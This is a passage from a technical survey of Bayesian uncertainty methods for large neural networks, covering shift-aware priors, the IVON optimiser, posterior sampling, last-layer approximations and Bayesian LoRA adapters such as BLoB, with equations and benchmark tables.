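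A large network can fit almost any curve where it has data, so an error this crude is unlikely within the training range. Beyond that range, the network's design and prior determine how the curve continues, and all the plausible weight settings may get it wrong. D'Angelo and Henning set this problem aside by assuming a correctly specified model, and they note that a distribution over weights does not account for the uncertainty that misspecification causes. Their pessimism about exact posteriors therefore applies even when the model is correctly specified.

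Statisticians who work with misspecified models have often used temperatures *above* 1, which slow the posterior's concentration on one answer. Wenzel and colleagues also cite Masegosa's proposal to replace the posterior with a distribution designed to favour diverse predictions. In theory, this distribution predicts better than the exact posterior when the model is misspecified.

### Priors that take account of shift

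For weights that the training data never test, Izmailov and colleagues proposed changing the prior in the first layer. They match it to $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the training inputs:

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A pixel that is always black contributes nothing to $\Sigma$, so its weight has a prior variance of $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, turning 100 such pixels white adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 10 under the earlier prior. In tests on small networks, the new prior made HMC competitive with deep ensembles on many shifted images, with the largest gains on noisy ones. On low-contrast images, HMC was still less accurate than a single ordinary network.

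Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, took nearly the opposite approach. In the usual Bayesian model, the posterior is the same whatever input arrives next. They let the prior depend on the new input $x^*$ as well as the training inputs, with the contribution of $x^*$ to the log prior being

$$\sum_y \log p(y \mid x^*, w).$$

This sum is highest when the network gives every class the same probability. With two classes, a weight setting that returns 50–50 for the new input gets about 25 times as much prior weight as one that returns 99% for either class. Training data that settle the prediction can outweigh this preference, but otherwise it pulls the prediction towards equal probabilities. Because it favours networks whose individual predictions are uncertain, it may raise total entropy more than it raises disagreement between networks.

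Computing a new posterior for every input would be too slow, so Slavutsky and Blei train a second network to produce the means and standard deviations of the weights from $x^*$. They imitate shifts by drawing small random samples from the training set, since the inputs in each sample differ somewhat from those in the full set. They report better accuracy and calibration under shift than existing methods. However, only the final layer is Bayesian, so if the fixed layers beneath it turn an unfamiliar input into familiar-looking features, the adapted prior receives little information about the shift.

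Izmailov and colleagues' prior makes the network ignore a change in the black corner pixel, so it gives no warning, while Slavutsky and Blei's prior is meant to make the network less certain. Ignoring the change is right if it comes from sensor noise, but could produce a confident mistake if the camera has moved and part of the digit now lies in the corner. The training images can't show which has happened, because the corner was black in all of them.

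## Why the weight posterior of a large model is hard to approximate

The posterior over a large language model's billions of weights is hard to approximate for several reasons. More hardware would make it easier to store the distribution and run the sampled networks, but we still would not know which prior and likelihood describe a chatbot's training, or have an exact posterior to check an approximation against.

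### Storing the distribution

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The standard deviations of a mean-field Gaussian double this to 280 gigabytes. A full covariance matrix, counting each pair of weights once, would have

$$\frac{(7\times 10^{10})^2}{2} \approx 2.5\times 10^{21}$$

entries, or about five billion terabytes.

Doubling the parameters need not double the memory used in training, because ordinary training already stores extra numbers for each weight. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. The variational optimiser IVON also keeps two running averages, and computes the standard deviation from one of them. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, therefore expect it to need no more memory than AdamW.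 *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) reports that IVON's peak memory was slightly higher for one model that answers questions about images and moderately higher for a larger version, which IVON also took 4.2% longer to train. Memory therefore rules out full covariances for a whole model, but not the mean-field approximation.

### Running the sampled networks

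Running ten sampled networks takes ten times the computation of running one. Researchers who sample networks with methods related to HMC may keep thousands of samples, and Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a prediction with these methods takes up to 1,000 times the computation of a prediction with an ordinary network.

The software that serves language models is also an obstacle, because it gains speed by passing many requests through one set of weights. Venkatkrishna and colleagues generated 16 answers to each training question. Dividing the answers among four sampled networks hardly changed the amount of arithmetic, but it lengthened each training step from 2.7 minutes to 4.2.

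Drawing a few samples of the weights may not improve the warning that a prediction is unreliable. In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with IVON and measured how many images each could classify while keeping the error rate on those images at 1%.

| How the prediction was made | Computation, relative to one sampled network | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, % answered | Vision transformer on CIFAR-100, % answered |
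|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights only | about 1 | 23.7 | 52.8 |
| Two sampled networks | 2 | 22.2 | 54.2 |
| Four sampled networks | 4 | 23.0 | 56.0 |
| Variance propagation | 2.6 to 2.9 | 23.8 | 56.9 |

On ImageNet, the single network with the mean weights beat the average of four sampled ones. On CIFAR-100, sampling helped.

Variance propagation, the method in the last row, replaces sampling with one pass that carries a mean and a variance for every value inside the network. Suppose a weight has mean $\mu_w$ and variance $\sigma_w^2$, and the value it multiplies has mean $\mu_a$ and variance $\sigma_a^2$. If the two are independent, their product has mean $\mu_w\mu_a$ and variance

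$$\sigma_w^2\sigma_a^2 + \mu_w^2\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_w^2\mu_a^2.$$

Each unit adds up these means and variances over its inputs. The method ignores correlations between units because storing them for a transformer would take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much memory. The resulting errors build up from layer to layer, so Wieczorek and colleagues rescale the variances by factors fitted to held-out data. They tested the method on image classifiers and models that answer questions about images, but not on models that write text.

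### Separate and curved regions of good weights

A tiny network that computes $w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$ makes identical predictions with weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 2)$ and $(4, 0.5)$, because only the product $w_1 w_2$ matters when $w_1$ is positive. All the settings with a product of 2 lie on a curve. The midpoint between these two settings, $(2.5, 1.25)$, has a product of about 3.1, so it fits badly. Variational training avoids such bad settings, so it covers only a short stretch of the curve.

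Nothing is lost in this example, since every point on the curve makes the same predictions. Larger networks can also have distant regions of good weights that make different predictions, as Fisher and Marzouk found in small networks. Retraining from new random starting weights can reach more of these regions, but for a language model each start would mean repeating pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times takes much less computation, but the resulting weights probably stay in the same region.

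Networks in different regions of weight space can still make similar predictions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that averaging the weights of separately trained graph networks produced a network with worse predictions, which suggests that the original networks lay in different regions. Yet the original networks' predictions differed very little.

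### What the posterior should describe

Bayes' rule needs a prior and a likelihood. Pretraining supplies a natural likelihood, the probability that the model gives to each next token (a word or part of a word). Developers then train the model on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on rewards for correct solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers it learns from, so there is no fixed data set. The rewards are also not probabilities of observed data.

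One way round this is to put any training loss where the negative log-likelihood would go. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, minimise

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_q\big[\bar\ell(w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss per example and $\lambda$ sets how much the data count against the prior. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and $\lambda$ is the number of examples, this is the ordinary variational objective. Otherwise the result is still a distribution over weights, but Bayes' rule no longer fixes how wide it should be.

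Venkatkrishna and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a billion when they trained one model by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. This in effect counts each problem nearly 59,000 times, and it makes the standard deviations about 240 times smaller than $\lambda = 17{,}000$ would for the same curvature of the loss. They chose the value because it trained well. With $\lambda$ ten times smaller, their best method collapsed and solved no problems, and with $\lambda$ ten times larger, its average score fell from 44.0% to 41.4%. The value that gives the best mathematics scores need not make disagreement a good sign of error, just as the dropout rate that gives the best accuracy need not.

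*Train for Many, Update with One* (Lim, Minut and colleagues, 2026) moves further from Bayes' rule. It trains for at least one of $K$ sampled networks to solve a problem, by minimising the probability that all $K$ fail. If one sampled network fails with probability $F$, that probability is $F^K$, and its gradient is the gradient of $F$ multiplied by $KF^{K-1}$. For ten networks, the multiplier is 3.9 on a problem that each fails 90% of the time and 0.02 on one that each fails half the time. On a set of hard mazes, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.8% when the weights had a fixed amount of noise. This is useful if the correct attempt can be identified. But the objective rewards varied attempts at hard problems, so the variety need not reflect what the training data leave undetermined.

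Language models also learn from their prompts, and a weight posterior given the training data does not capture this learning. Qchohi and Rossi varied the number of worked examples in the prompt from 1 to 32 while leaving the weight distribution unchanged. Average entropy, the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty, fell as they added examples, so information in the prompt reduced this uncertainty without any new training data. If every sampled network gives the same uncertain prediction, mutual information will be low even if one more sentence in the prompt would make the answer clear.

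### No exact posterior to compare with

On small problems, researchers can compare an approximation with the results of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Running HMC on even a 20-layer image classifier took 512 of Google's processors, and nobody has an equivalent reference for a language model with billions of weights.

IVON's results on smaller networks are somewhat reassuring. An entry that combined several models, each trained separately with an early version of IVON, won both tracks of a 2021 competition. The competition judged methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior computed on hundreds of processors. This result doesn't show that IVON remains accurate for a network thousands of times larger, trained on different data by a different procedure. Researchers can still use labelled questions to test whether disagreement among networks sampled from the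 approximate posterior reveals errors at that size. If it doesn't, they can't easily tell whether the approximation removed the disagreement or networks sampled from the exact posterior would have agreed too.

### How IVON works

IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) is the strongest evidence that variational training can work on large networks. Like VOGN, it uses natural-gradient steps to fit a Gaussian over the weights, treating them as independent. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) attributes variational training's poor reputation partly to earlier attempts that applied standard deep-learning optimisers directly to the variational objective.

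IVON estimates the curvature of the loss by combining the usual average gradient with the random noise in the weights, whereas VOGN needed a separate gradient for every example in the minibatch. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each weight, $h$ is the running estimate of curvature, and $\delta$ is the weight decay, which stands in for the prior. Training starts with $\mu$ at the network's initial weights, $h$ at a chosen constant and the average gradient $g$ at zero. Each step runs as follows.

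1. Draw weights $w$ from the current Gaussian and compute the average gradient $\hat g$ of the minibatch loss at those weights.
2. Estimate the curvature from that gradient and the noise in the draw:
$$\hat h = \hat g\,\frac{w-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$
3. Update the running average of the gradient:
$$g \leftarrow \beta_1 g + (1-\beta_1)\hat g.$$
4. Update the running estimate of curvature:
$$h \leftarrow \beta_2 h + (1-\beta_2)\hat h + \frac{(1-\beta_2)^2 (h-\hat h)^2}{2(h+\delta)}.$$
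5. Correct the average gradient for having started at zero, where $t$ is the number of steps so far:
$$\bar g = \frac{g}{1-\beta_1^t}.$$
6. Move the mean, taking smaller steps where the curvature is high:
$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha\,\frac{\bar g + \delta\mu}{h+\delta}.$$
7. Recompute the standard deviation:
$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}}.$$

A single weight with loss $2(w-1)^2$ shows why the second step works. The curvature of this loss is 4 everywhere. With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a draw of 0.5 has a gradient of $-2$, so the estimate is $-2 \times 0.5/0.25 = -4$. A draw of $-0.5$ has a gradient of $-6$, so the estimate is 12. Both estimates are far off, but their average is 4. Because single estimates are noisy, $\beta_2$ has to be very close to 1. At 0.99995, which Shen and colleagues recommend, the running estimate averages over roughly the last 20,000 steps.

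A negative estimate could push $h+\delta$ below zero, making the standard deviation undefined. The last term in the fourth step prevents this by ensuring that a single step never reduces $h+\delta$ by more than half.

### What the IVON experiments tested

Shen and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from scratch on about 50 billion tokens of web text, using the optimisers IVON and AdamW. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The largest model, with 773 million weights, reached a perplexity of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, so the IVON version gave the right token about 3% more probability on a typical prediction. IVON also lowered perplexity from 14.5 to 14.1 for the model with 355 million weights and from 18.1 to 17.9 for the one with 125 million. Both optimisers took almost the same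 time to run.

They also trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 26 million weights, on ImageNet.

| Training and prediction | Accuracy, % | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2 | 0.066 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 76.6 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3 | 0.035 |
| IVON, average of 64 sampled networks | 77.5 | 0.022 |

Calibration error fell from 0.066 to 0.022, but about 70% of that drop came without any sampling. A single network with IVON's mean weights had an error of 0.035, and ordinary stochastic gradient descent came close to that. Averaging over the posterior produced the rest of the drop.

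Further uncertainty tests used a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10. IVON matched Monte Carlo dropout and VOGN on calibration and had a much lower calibration error than Bayes by Backprop (0.008 against 0.053), though an ensemble of five ordinary networks was more accurate. IVON separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.892, against 0.867 for an ordinary network, and from pictures of flowers with an AUROC of 0.890, against 0.863. Shen and colleagues also plotted one example in which IVON was suitably uncertain in a gap between clusters of data, where Foong and colleagues had found mean-field methods overconfident.

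The language experiments covered perplexity, scores on standard language-understanding tasks and a method for merging fine-tuned models, but not error detection. Averaging over more than eight sampled GPT-2 models improved perplexity further, so the sampled models differed in a useful way. But Shen and colleagues did not check whether they differed most where the prediction was wrong.

The closest later tests are on answering questions about images and sound. Wieczorek and colleagues credit *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* and *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) with substantial gains in selective prediction. But in their own test on questions about images, a model using only IVON's mean weights could answer 22.1% of questions at an error rate of 1%, compared with 21.8% when averaging two sampled models.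 Models for this benchmark usually score a fixed list of answers, so the task is closer to classification than to writing text.

### The largest models trained with IVON

As of late 2026, the largest language models trained with IVON appear to be Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5-Math, each with 7 billion weights. After ordinary pretraining, Venkatkrishna and colleagues fine-tuned both models with IVON on about two million example answers, then used IVON for reinforcement learning. Pretraining from scratch with IVON is still done on much smaller models, such as the 125-million-weight GPT-2 in *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025).

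The distribution learned in fine-tuning contained little information about individual weights. IVON starts every weight with the same curvature estimate, and at the end more than 92% of the estimates were within 10% of that starting value. The standard deviations of those weights had changed by about 5% at most, so the weights got almost the same noise regardless of how precisely the data determined them. Venkatkrishna and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning was too short and that learning the distribution during pretraining might work better, but they lacked the computing power to try it. But IVON kept adjusting the noise during reinforcement learning, and when the researchers replaced the adjusted noise with equal, fixed noise of the same overall size, their method did worse than standard training.

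The researchers used the sampled models in the hope that different weights would find solutions the original model missed. Changing the weights can change which token a model ranks first, whereas raising the temperature only makes unlikely tokens more common. The best version raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 43.0% to 44.0% for Olmo 3 and from 45.4% to 46.9% for Qwen. Nobody tested whether disagreement among these models could flag a wrong answer.

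### The case for sampling instead

Sommer and Rügamer think researchers should stop refining Gaussian approximations and instead sample from the posterior, which requires no assumption about its shape. They report that recent samplers, started from a trained network, take about as long to run as the training did. In one small regression problem, a single run of 1,000 samples predicted about as well as an ensemble of 35 networks. They recommend many parallel runs from separately trained networks, since one run explores the posterior slowly. They would store all the samples on disk and later distil them into a smaller set that takes less computation to use.

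Most of their evidence comes from image models with between 11 million and 73 million weights. Their one language example sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in Llama 3, or less than 3%. Sampling improved the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, but it also raised the loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40. Because unfamiliar text is not the same as a wrong answer, this result doesn't show how well the samples would detect errors.

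Sommer and Rügamer argue that any organisation able to train a model like GPT-5 could afford to store many copies of it. That seems right, since a thousand copies of a 70-billion-weight model would take 140 terabytes. Running a thousand copies for every answer is a much bigger problem. They acknowledge that prediction is the main practical bottleneck, and they emphasise distillation for that reason. They also accept that nobody can guarantee that a sampler has converged when applied to a large network, and they defend sampling as a better approximation rather than an exact method.

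Sommer and Rügamer are more cautious about open-ended text, where they say the exact benefits of epistemic uncertainty "are still unclear". A model can be certain about which continuations are plausible and still write something different each time, because many continuations are acceptable. They see a stronger case where a language model acts as a classifier, for example in sorting patients by urgency. The possible answers are then fixed in advance, and the usual measures of disagreement apply directly. For very large models, they suggest sampling only a subset of the weights, such as small adapters.

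### Treating only the last layer as uncertain

Restricting the distribution to the last layer removes most of the extra computation. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of features that the earlier layers compute from an input. If the last layer's weights are Gaussian with mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$, the output score is Gaussian too, with mean and variance

$$m = \bar w^{\top}\phi(x), \qquad s^2 = \phi(x)^{\top} S\, \phi(x).$$

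One pass through the network gives both the prediction and its uncertainty, with no sampling. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), from Google and Google DeepMind, uses this approach with 64 features, so a full covariance matrix for one output has 4,096 entries. The added memory is less than 0.1% of what the parameters use. Even with 8,192 features, the matrix would have 67 million entries, which is small compared with 70 billion weights.

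To turn uncertain scores into probabilities, the Google method divides each score by

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi s^2}{8}}$$

before applying softmax. With two classes and scores of 5 and 0, the usual probability of the first class is 99.3%. If $s^2$ is 10, the scores become 2.25 and 0 and the probability drops to 90%. The top answer stays the same.

As with the last-layer methods that Ovadia and colleagues tested, the warning depends entirely on the features. If the earlier layers make an unfamiliar input look familiar, a problem called feature collapse, $s^2$ will be small. The Google method constrains the earlier layers so that inputs that are far apart have features that are far apart:

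$$c_1\|x_1-x_2\| \le \|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\| \le c_2\|x_1-x_2\|.$$

As an alternative, it appends the raw input to the features. With either change, the uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

The Google experiments covered regression, where the inputs are numbers and distance has a fairly clear meaning. Distance between texts is harder to interpret. Adding "not" to a question can reverse the answer, while two questions with no words in common can have the same answer. A language model's layers are useful partly because they shrink some differences in wording and magnify others, and a constraint that preserves distances between inputs could interfere with that. Imposing such a constraint on an existing model would probably also require retraining.

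### Whether disagreement shrinks as models grow

Even a good approximation would be of little use if large networks hardly disagreed. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that disagreement does shrink with size. He divides networks into groups and treats the average prediction of each group as the prediction of one larger model. As the groups grow, their averages approach the same value, so the larger models disagree less and less. If the individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, averages of 16 have a standard deviation of 0.05. Mutual information, which is roughly proportional to the variance, falls to about a sixteenth.

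Kirsch suggests that a wide network may resemble one of these groups, because its layers average over many units. Comparing several wide networks would then be like comparing group averages, and would miss most of the disagreement because it lies inside each network.

To test the effect of grouping, Kirsch divided 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into groups of between 1 and 12 and averaged the predictions within each group. As the groups grew, the mutual information on photographs of house numbers shrank towards zero, and it became slightly worse at detecting them as unfamiliar. Part of the drop occurs because groups of 12 leave only two averages to compare, and calculating mutual information from so few predictions underestimates it. But when disagreements are small, this reduces mutual information by a factor of only about two, while averaging reduces it by a factor of 12.

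The evidence about width comes from ensembles of ten networks that classify digits. Kirsch made the networks up to 128 times wider and tested how well their uncertainty separated digits from pictures of clothing.

| Width | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, total entropy | Average mutual information on clothing minus that on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.824 | 0.833 | 0.188 |
| 8× | 0.842 | 0.847 | 0.144 |
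| 128× | 0.848 | 0.851 | 0.100 |

The gap in mutual information nearly halved, but the AUROC rose slightly, so the wider networks would mainly need a lower threshold. Total entropy did slightly better than mutual information at every width shown. Kirsch also cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection got significantly worse for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10, so detection may still suffer on data harder than digits.

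If wide networks do contain hidden disagreement, some of it should be recoverable. Kirsch learned ten masks for one wide digit classifier, each keeping a different part of its weights. The ten partial networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained ones, but their total entropy was worse at detecting images of clothing than the original network's entropy. For large pretrained image models, Kirsch split each prediction into predictions from different parts of the image. Disagreement between these predictions often helped decide which images to reject, but calibration got worse, and Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising".

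Kirsch accepts that these experiments do not prove that averaging inside the network causes the decline. Christensen and colleagues found that mutual information is limited when predictions are confident, and this may also contribute to the decline. Neither study tested language models.

These experiments also used ensembles of trained networks, whose predictions can agree where the exact posterior would be uncertain. In the tests by Foong and colleagues, the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network stayed uncertain between clusters of data. Close agreement among large trained networks is therefore weak evidence that their training data determine the answer.

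## Posteriors over the small adapters used in fine-tuning

A posterior over all the weights of a large language model is hard to approximate, so much recent work approximates one only over an adapter, a small set of new weights that fine-tuning adds to a pretrained model. The adapter has a few million weights, few enough for a mean-field posterior. Each of the billions of pretrained weights keeps a single value.

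### What LoRA changes

The most common kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

Here $B$ has as many rows as $W_0$ but only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and as many columns as $W_0$, where $r$ is the rank. With a typical width of 4,096 and rank of 8, $W_0$ has 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536. Developers usually adapt only some of a model's matrices. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, trained adapters with a total of 4.5 million weights for a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 that has 8 billion weights.

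Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. Their product is then zero, so the model is identical to the pretrained model when fine-tuning begins.

Sampled models can share one copy of $W_0$, so memory is no longer a serious problem, but computation still is, because each sampled adapter needs its own forward pass. Zhang and colleagues found that a run through one test set took 104 seconds with a plain adapter and 1,058 seconds with ten samples from BLoB, the best-known variational method for adapters.

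Laplace-LoRA, from the earlier paper *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), predates BLoB. It trains an adapter in the ordinary way, then uses the curvature of the loss to fit a Laplace approximation to it. It builds the covariance for each thin matrix from an 8 by 8 factor and a 4,096 by 4,096 factor. The larger factor is the same size as the pretrained matrix, so the method stores a compressed version of it. Prediction requires extra gradients and a lot of memory. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues could not run Laplace-LoRA on a model with 32 billion weights, even with 80 gigabytes of memory.

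### How BLoB works

*BLoB* (Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation; Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) adapts Bayes by Backprop to LoRA, so it learns the distribution during fine-tuning instead of afterwards. It learns a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of $A$, but only a single value for each entry of $B$.

Noise in both matrices would overwhelm the early stages of training. Suppose that $A$ turns some input into eight values of size 1, and the entries of $B$ have mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Each output of the layer then shifts at random by about 0.28 before any training. The shifts average to zero, but only over far more samples than it is practical to draw during training. If $B$ is exactly zero at the start, noise in $A$ has no effect at first, and its effect grows with $B$.

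The entries of $A$ are independent, but the entries of the full matrix are not:

$$W_{ij} = W_{0,ij} + \sum_{k=1}^{r} B_{ik}A_{kj}.$$

All 4,096 weights that carry input $j$ to the layer's outputs depend on the same eight random numbers, so they vary together. The whole matrix can vary in at most $8 \times 4{,}096 = 32{,}768$ independent directions, about 0.2% of the 16.8 million possible, and the distribution has no spread in the others.

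BLoB still treats weights that carry different inputs to the same output as independent. In the two-weight example, however, $w_2$ has to fall whenever $w_1$ rises, so BLoB would lose the same uncertainty as an ordinary mean-field method.

The missing directions also complicate the objective. A distribution with no spread in most directions has an infinite KL divergence from an ordinary Gaussian prior over all the weights. Wang and colleagues choose a prior that is centred on the pretrained weights and varies only in the same directions as the variational posterior. They prove that the divergence over the full matrix then equals the divergence over $A$ alone:

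$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big) = \frac{1}{2\sigma_p^2}\sum_{kj}\big(M_{kj}^2 + \Omega_{kj}^2\big) - \sum_{kj}\log\Omega_{kj} + \text{constant},$$

where $M$ and $\Omega$ hold the means and standard deviations of $A$, and $\sigma_p$ is the prior's standard deviation. The sums have 32,768 terms instead of 16.8 million. The convenience has a price, because this prior depends on $B$, which training fits to the data, whereas Bayes' rule assumes a prior chosen in advance.

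BLoB also stores each standard deviation as a square, $\Omega = G^2$, whereas Bayes by Backprop uses $\log(1+e^{\rho})$. The standard deviations start close to zero and have to grow during a short fine-tuning run. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the $\log\Omega$ term gives a gradient of $-20$ for $G$ but only about $-1$ for $\rho$, so the standard deviation grows much faster with the squared form. BLoB uses Flipout to reduce the noise in training, and one draw of the weights per step is enough.

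### BLoB's results

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 separately on six sets of questions about common sense, elementary science and short passages. Each question offers a fixed set of two or more answers. The researchers used the model as a classifier by comparing its scores for the tokens that stand for those answers.

The table gives averages over the six sets. Calibration error is in percentage points. The last column is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the right answer gets a higher probability. A value of 0.53 corresponds to a typical probability of 59% for the right answer, and 1.53 to 22%.

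| Method | Accuracy, % | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 77.7 | 18.1 | 1.53 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 78.3 | 17.3 | 1.43 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 77.3 | 19.3 | 1.48 |
| Bayes by Backprop on $A$ | 75.6 | 15.2 | 1.06 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.8 | 11.8 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, mean weights only | 78.7 | 12.1 | 0.69 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 77.6 | 5.1 | 0.53 |

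(The paper's two results tables swap the ensemble's figures on one question set with those of an adapter trained with weight decay. The alternative figure would lower the ensemble's calibration error to 19.0.)

BLoB cut the calibration error by more than two thirds with almost no change in accuracy. Nearly half of the improvement came from training with noise, since that much remained when the researchers used only the mean weights. Averaging ten samples produced the rest but lowered accuracy by about one point.

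Dropout and ensembles did well on images but hardly helped here. Laplace-LoRA was erratic. On the easier of two science sets, it was right 80% of the time but had a calibration error of 33 points. Overconfidence can account for at most 20 of those points, so at least 13 must have come from underconfidence. On the harder set, it failed to train under the shared settings, so Wang and colleagues had to tune it separately.

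The tests under distribution shift used adapters trained on one set of elementary science questions. The smaller shift was to two other school-level sets, and the larger was to college chemistry and physics.

| Method | Smaller shift: accuracy, % | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood | Larger shift: accuracy, % | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 70.7 | 19.3 | 1.04 | 34.7 | 25.7 | 1.61 |
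| Monte Carlo dropout | 72.5 | 17.4 | 0.98 | 35.9 | 23.7 | 1.63 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 71.3 | 7.0 | 0.78 | 37.2 | 14.8 | 1.34 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 72.0 | 7.2 | 0.76 | 37.9 | 12.3 | 1.36 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 72.0 | 7.5 | 0.72 | 38.2 | 14.0 | 1.42 |

BLoB's clear lead in calibration disappeared on less familiar questions. The ensemble and Laplace-LoRA were about as well calibrated as BLoB after the smaller shift, and Laplace-LoRA was better calibrated than BLoB after the larger one. Strangely, the ensemble was better calibrated on the slightly unfamiliar questions than on the familiar ones.

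The college questions each have four possible answers. A model that gave each answer a probability of 25% would have a negative log-likelihood of 1.39, which is better than BLoB's and only slightly worse than the best in the table. On these questions the Bayesian methods mostly reduced unjustified confidence, and the fine-tuned model had little knowledge that would have justified confidence.

### Four successors

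Later methods change which part of the adapter is random. Their papers report results on the same six question sets but with different base models, so the table compares each method with plain LoRA on the same model. The figures for training-free Bayesianisation come from tests by Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | What varies between samples | Base model | Accuracy, % | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
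|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLoB | every entry of $A$ | Llama 2, 7 billion | 77.7 → 77.6 | 18.1 → 5.1 | 1.53 → 0.53 |
| IVON-LoRA | every entry of $A$ and $B$ | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 79.5 → 80.7 | 18.7 → 10.1 | 1.74 → 0.65 |
| Training-free | every entry of $A$, with one overall noise level | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.1 → 84.3 | 12.1 → 4.9 | 0.73 → 0.42 |
| ScalaBL | eight numbers per adapted matrix | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 87.9 → 87.6 | 10.1 → 4.0 | 0.88 → 0.30 |
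| DALorRA | eight on/off switches per adapted matrix | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.1 → 85.1 | 12.1 → 4.1 | 0.73 → 0.43 |

Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, replaced the usual optimiser with IVON, which made each training step less than 1% longer. After training, they set the 10% of adapter weights with the highest variance to zero. On the same 3-billion-weight model, IVON-LoRA was more accurate than BLoB (80.7% against 78.4%), but its calibration error was nearly twice as high (10.1 against 5.4).

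IVON-LoRA also solved more mathematical word problems than plain LoRA (68.7% against 66.9%), using a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and a majority vote over 32 written solutions. A single model with IVON's mean weights solved 68.3%, so sampling the weights contributed only a small part of the gain.

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a trained adapter and searches for the largest amount of noise it can tolerate.

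1. Rewrite the product $BA$ so that the columns of $B$ are at right angles, with lengths $d_1, \dots, d_r$. The product itself does not change.
2. Give every entry in row $i$ of $A$ a standard deviation of $\sigma_q/d_i$. If $\sigma_q$ is 0.01, a column of length 2 gets noise of 0.005 and a column of length 0.5 gets 0.02, so both add the same noise to the full matrix.
3. Search for the largest $\sigma_q$ that changes the loss on some familiar data by no more than a set tolerance, typically 0.3%.

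Shi and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this search has the same solution as a variational objective with some weight on the divergence from the prior. But the tolerance determines that weight, so it also sets how much the sampled models disagree, as a dropout rate does. On the six question sets combined, the method cut Llama 3.1's calibration error from 4.7 to 1.1, but testing time rose from 118 seconds to 1,114. Adding noise only to the last layer took 182 seconds and gave almost the same calibration error.

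ScalaBL, the method of Samplawski and colleagues, inserts a random list $s$ of $r$ numbers between the two matrices:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A.$$

ScalaBL adds 912 parameters to the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, while BLoB adds 1.6 million. ScalaBL can also represent the dependence in the two-weight example. With $B = 1$, $A = (1, -1)$ and a random $s$, one weight falls by exactly as much as the other rises. But the method doesn't guarantee that training will find such a direction, because training also chooses $A$ and $B$ to fit the answers.

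DALorRA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, treats the product $BA$ as a sum of eight simple matrices and switches each of them on or off at random:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_j\, b_j a_j, \qquad z_j \in \{0, 1\}.$$

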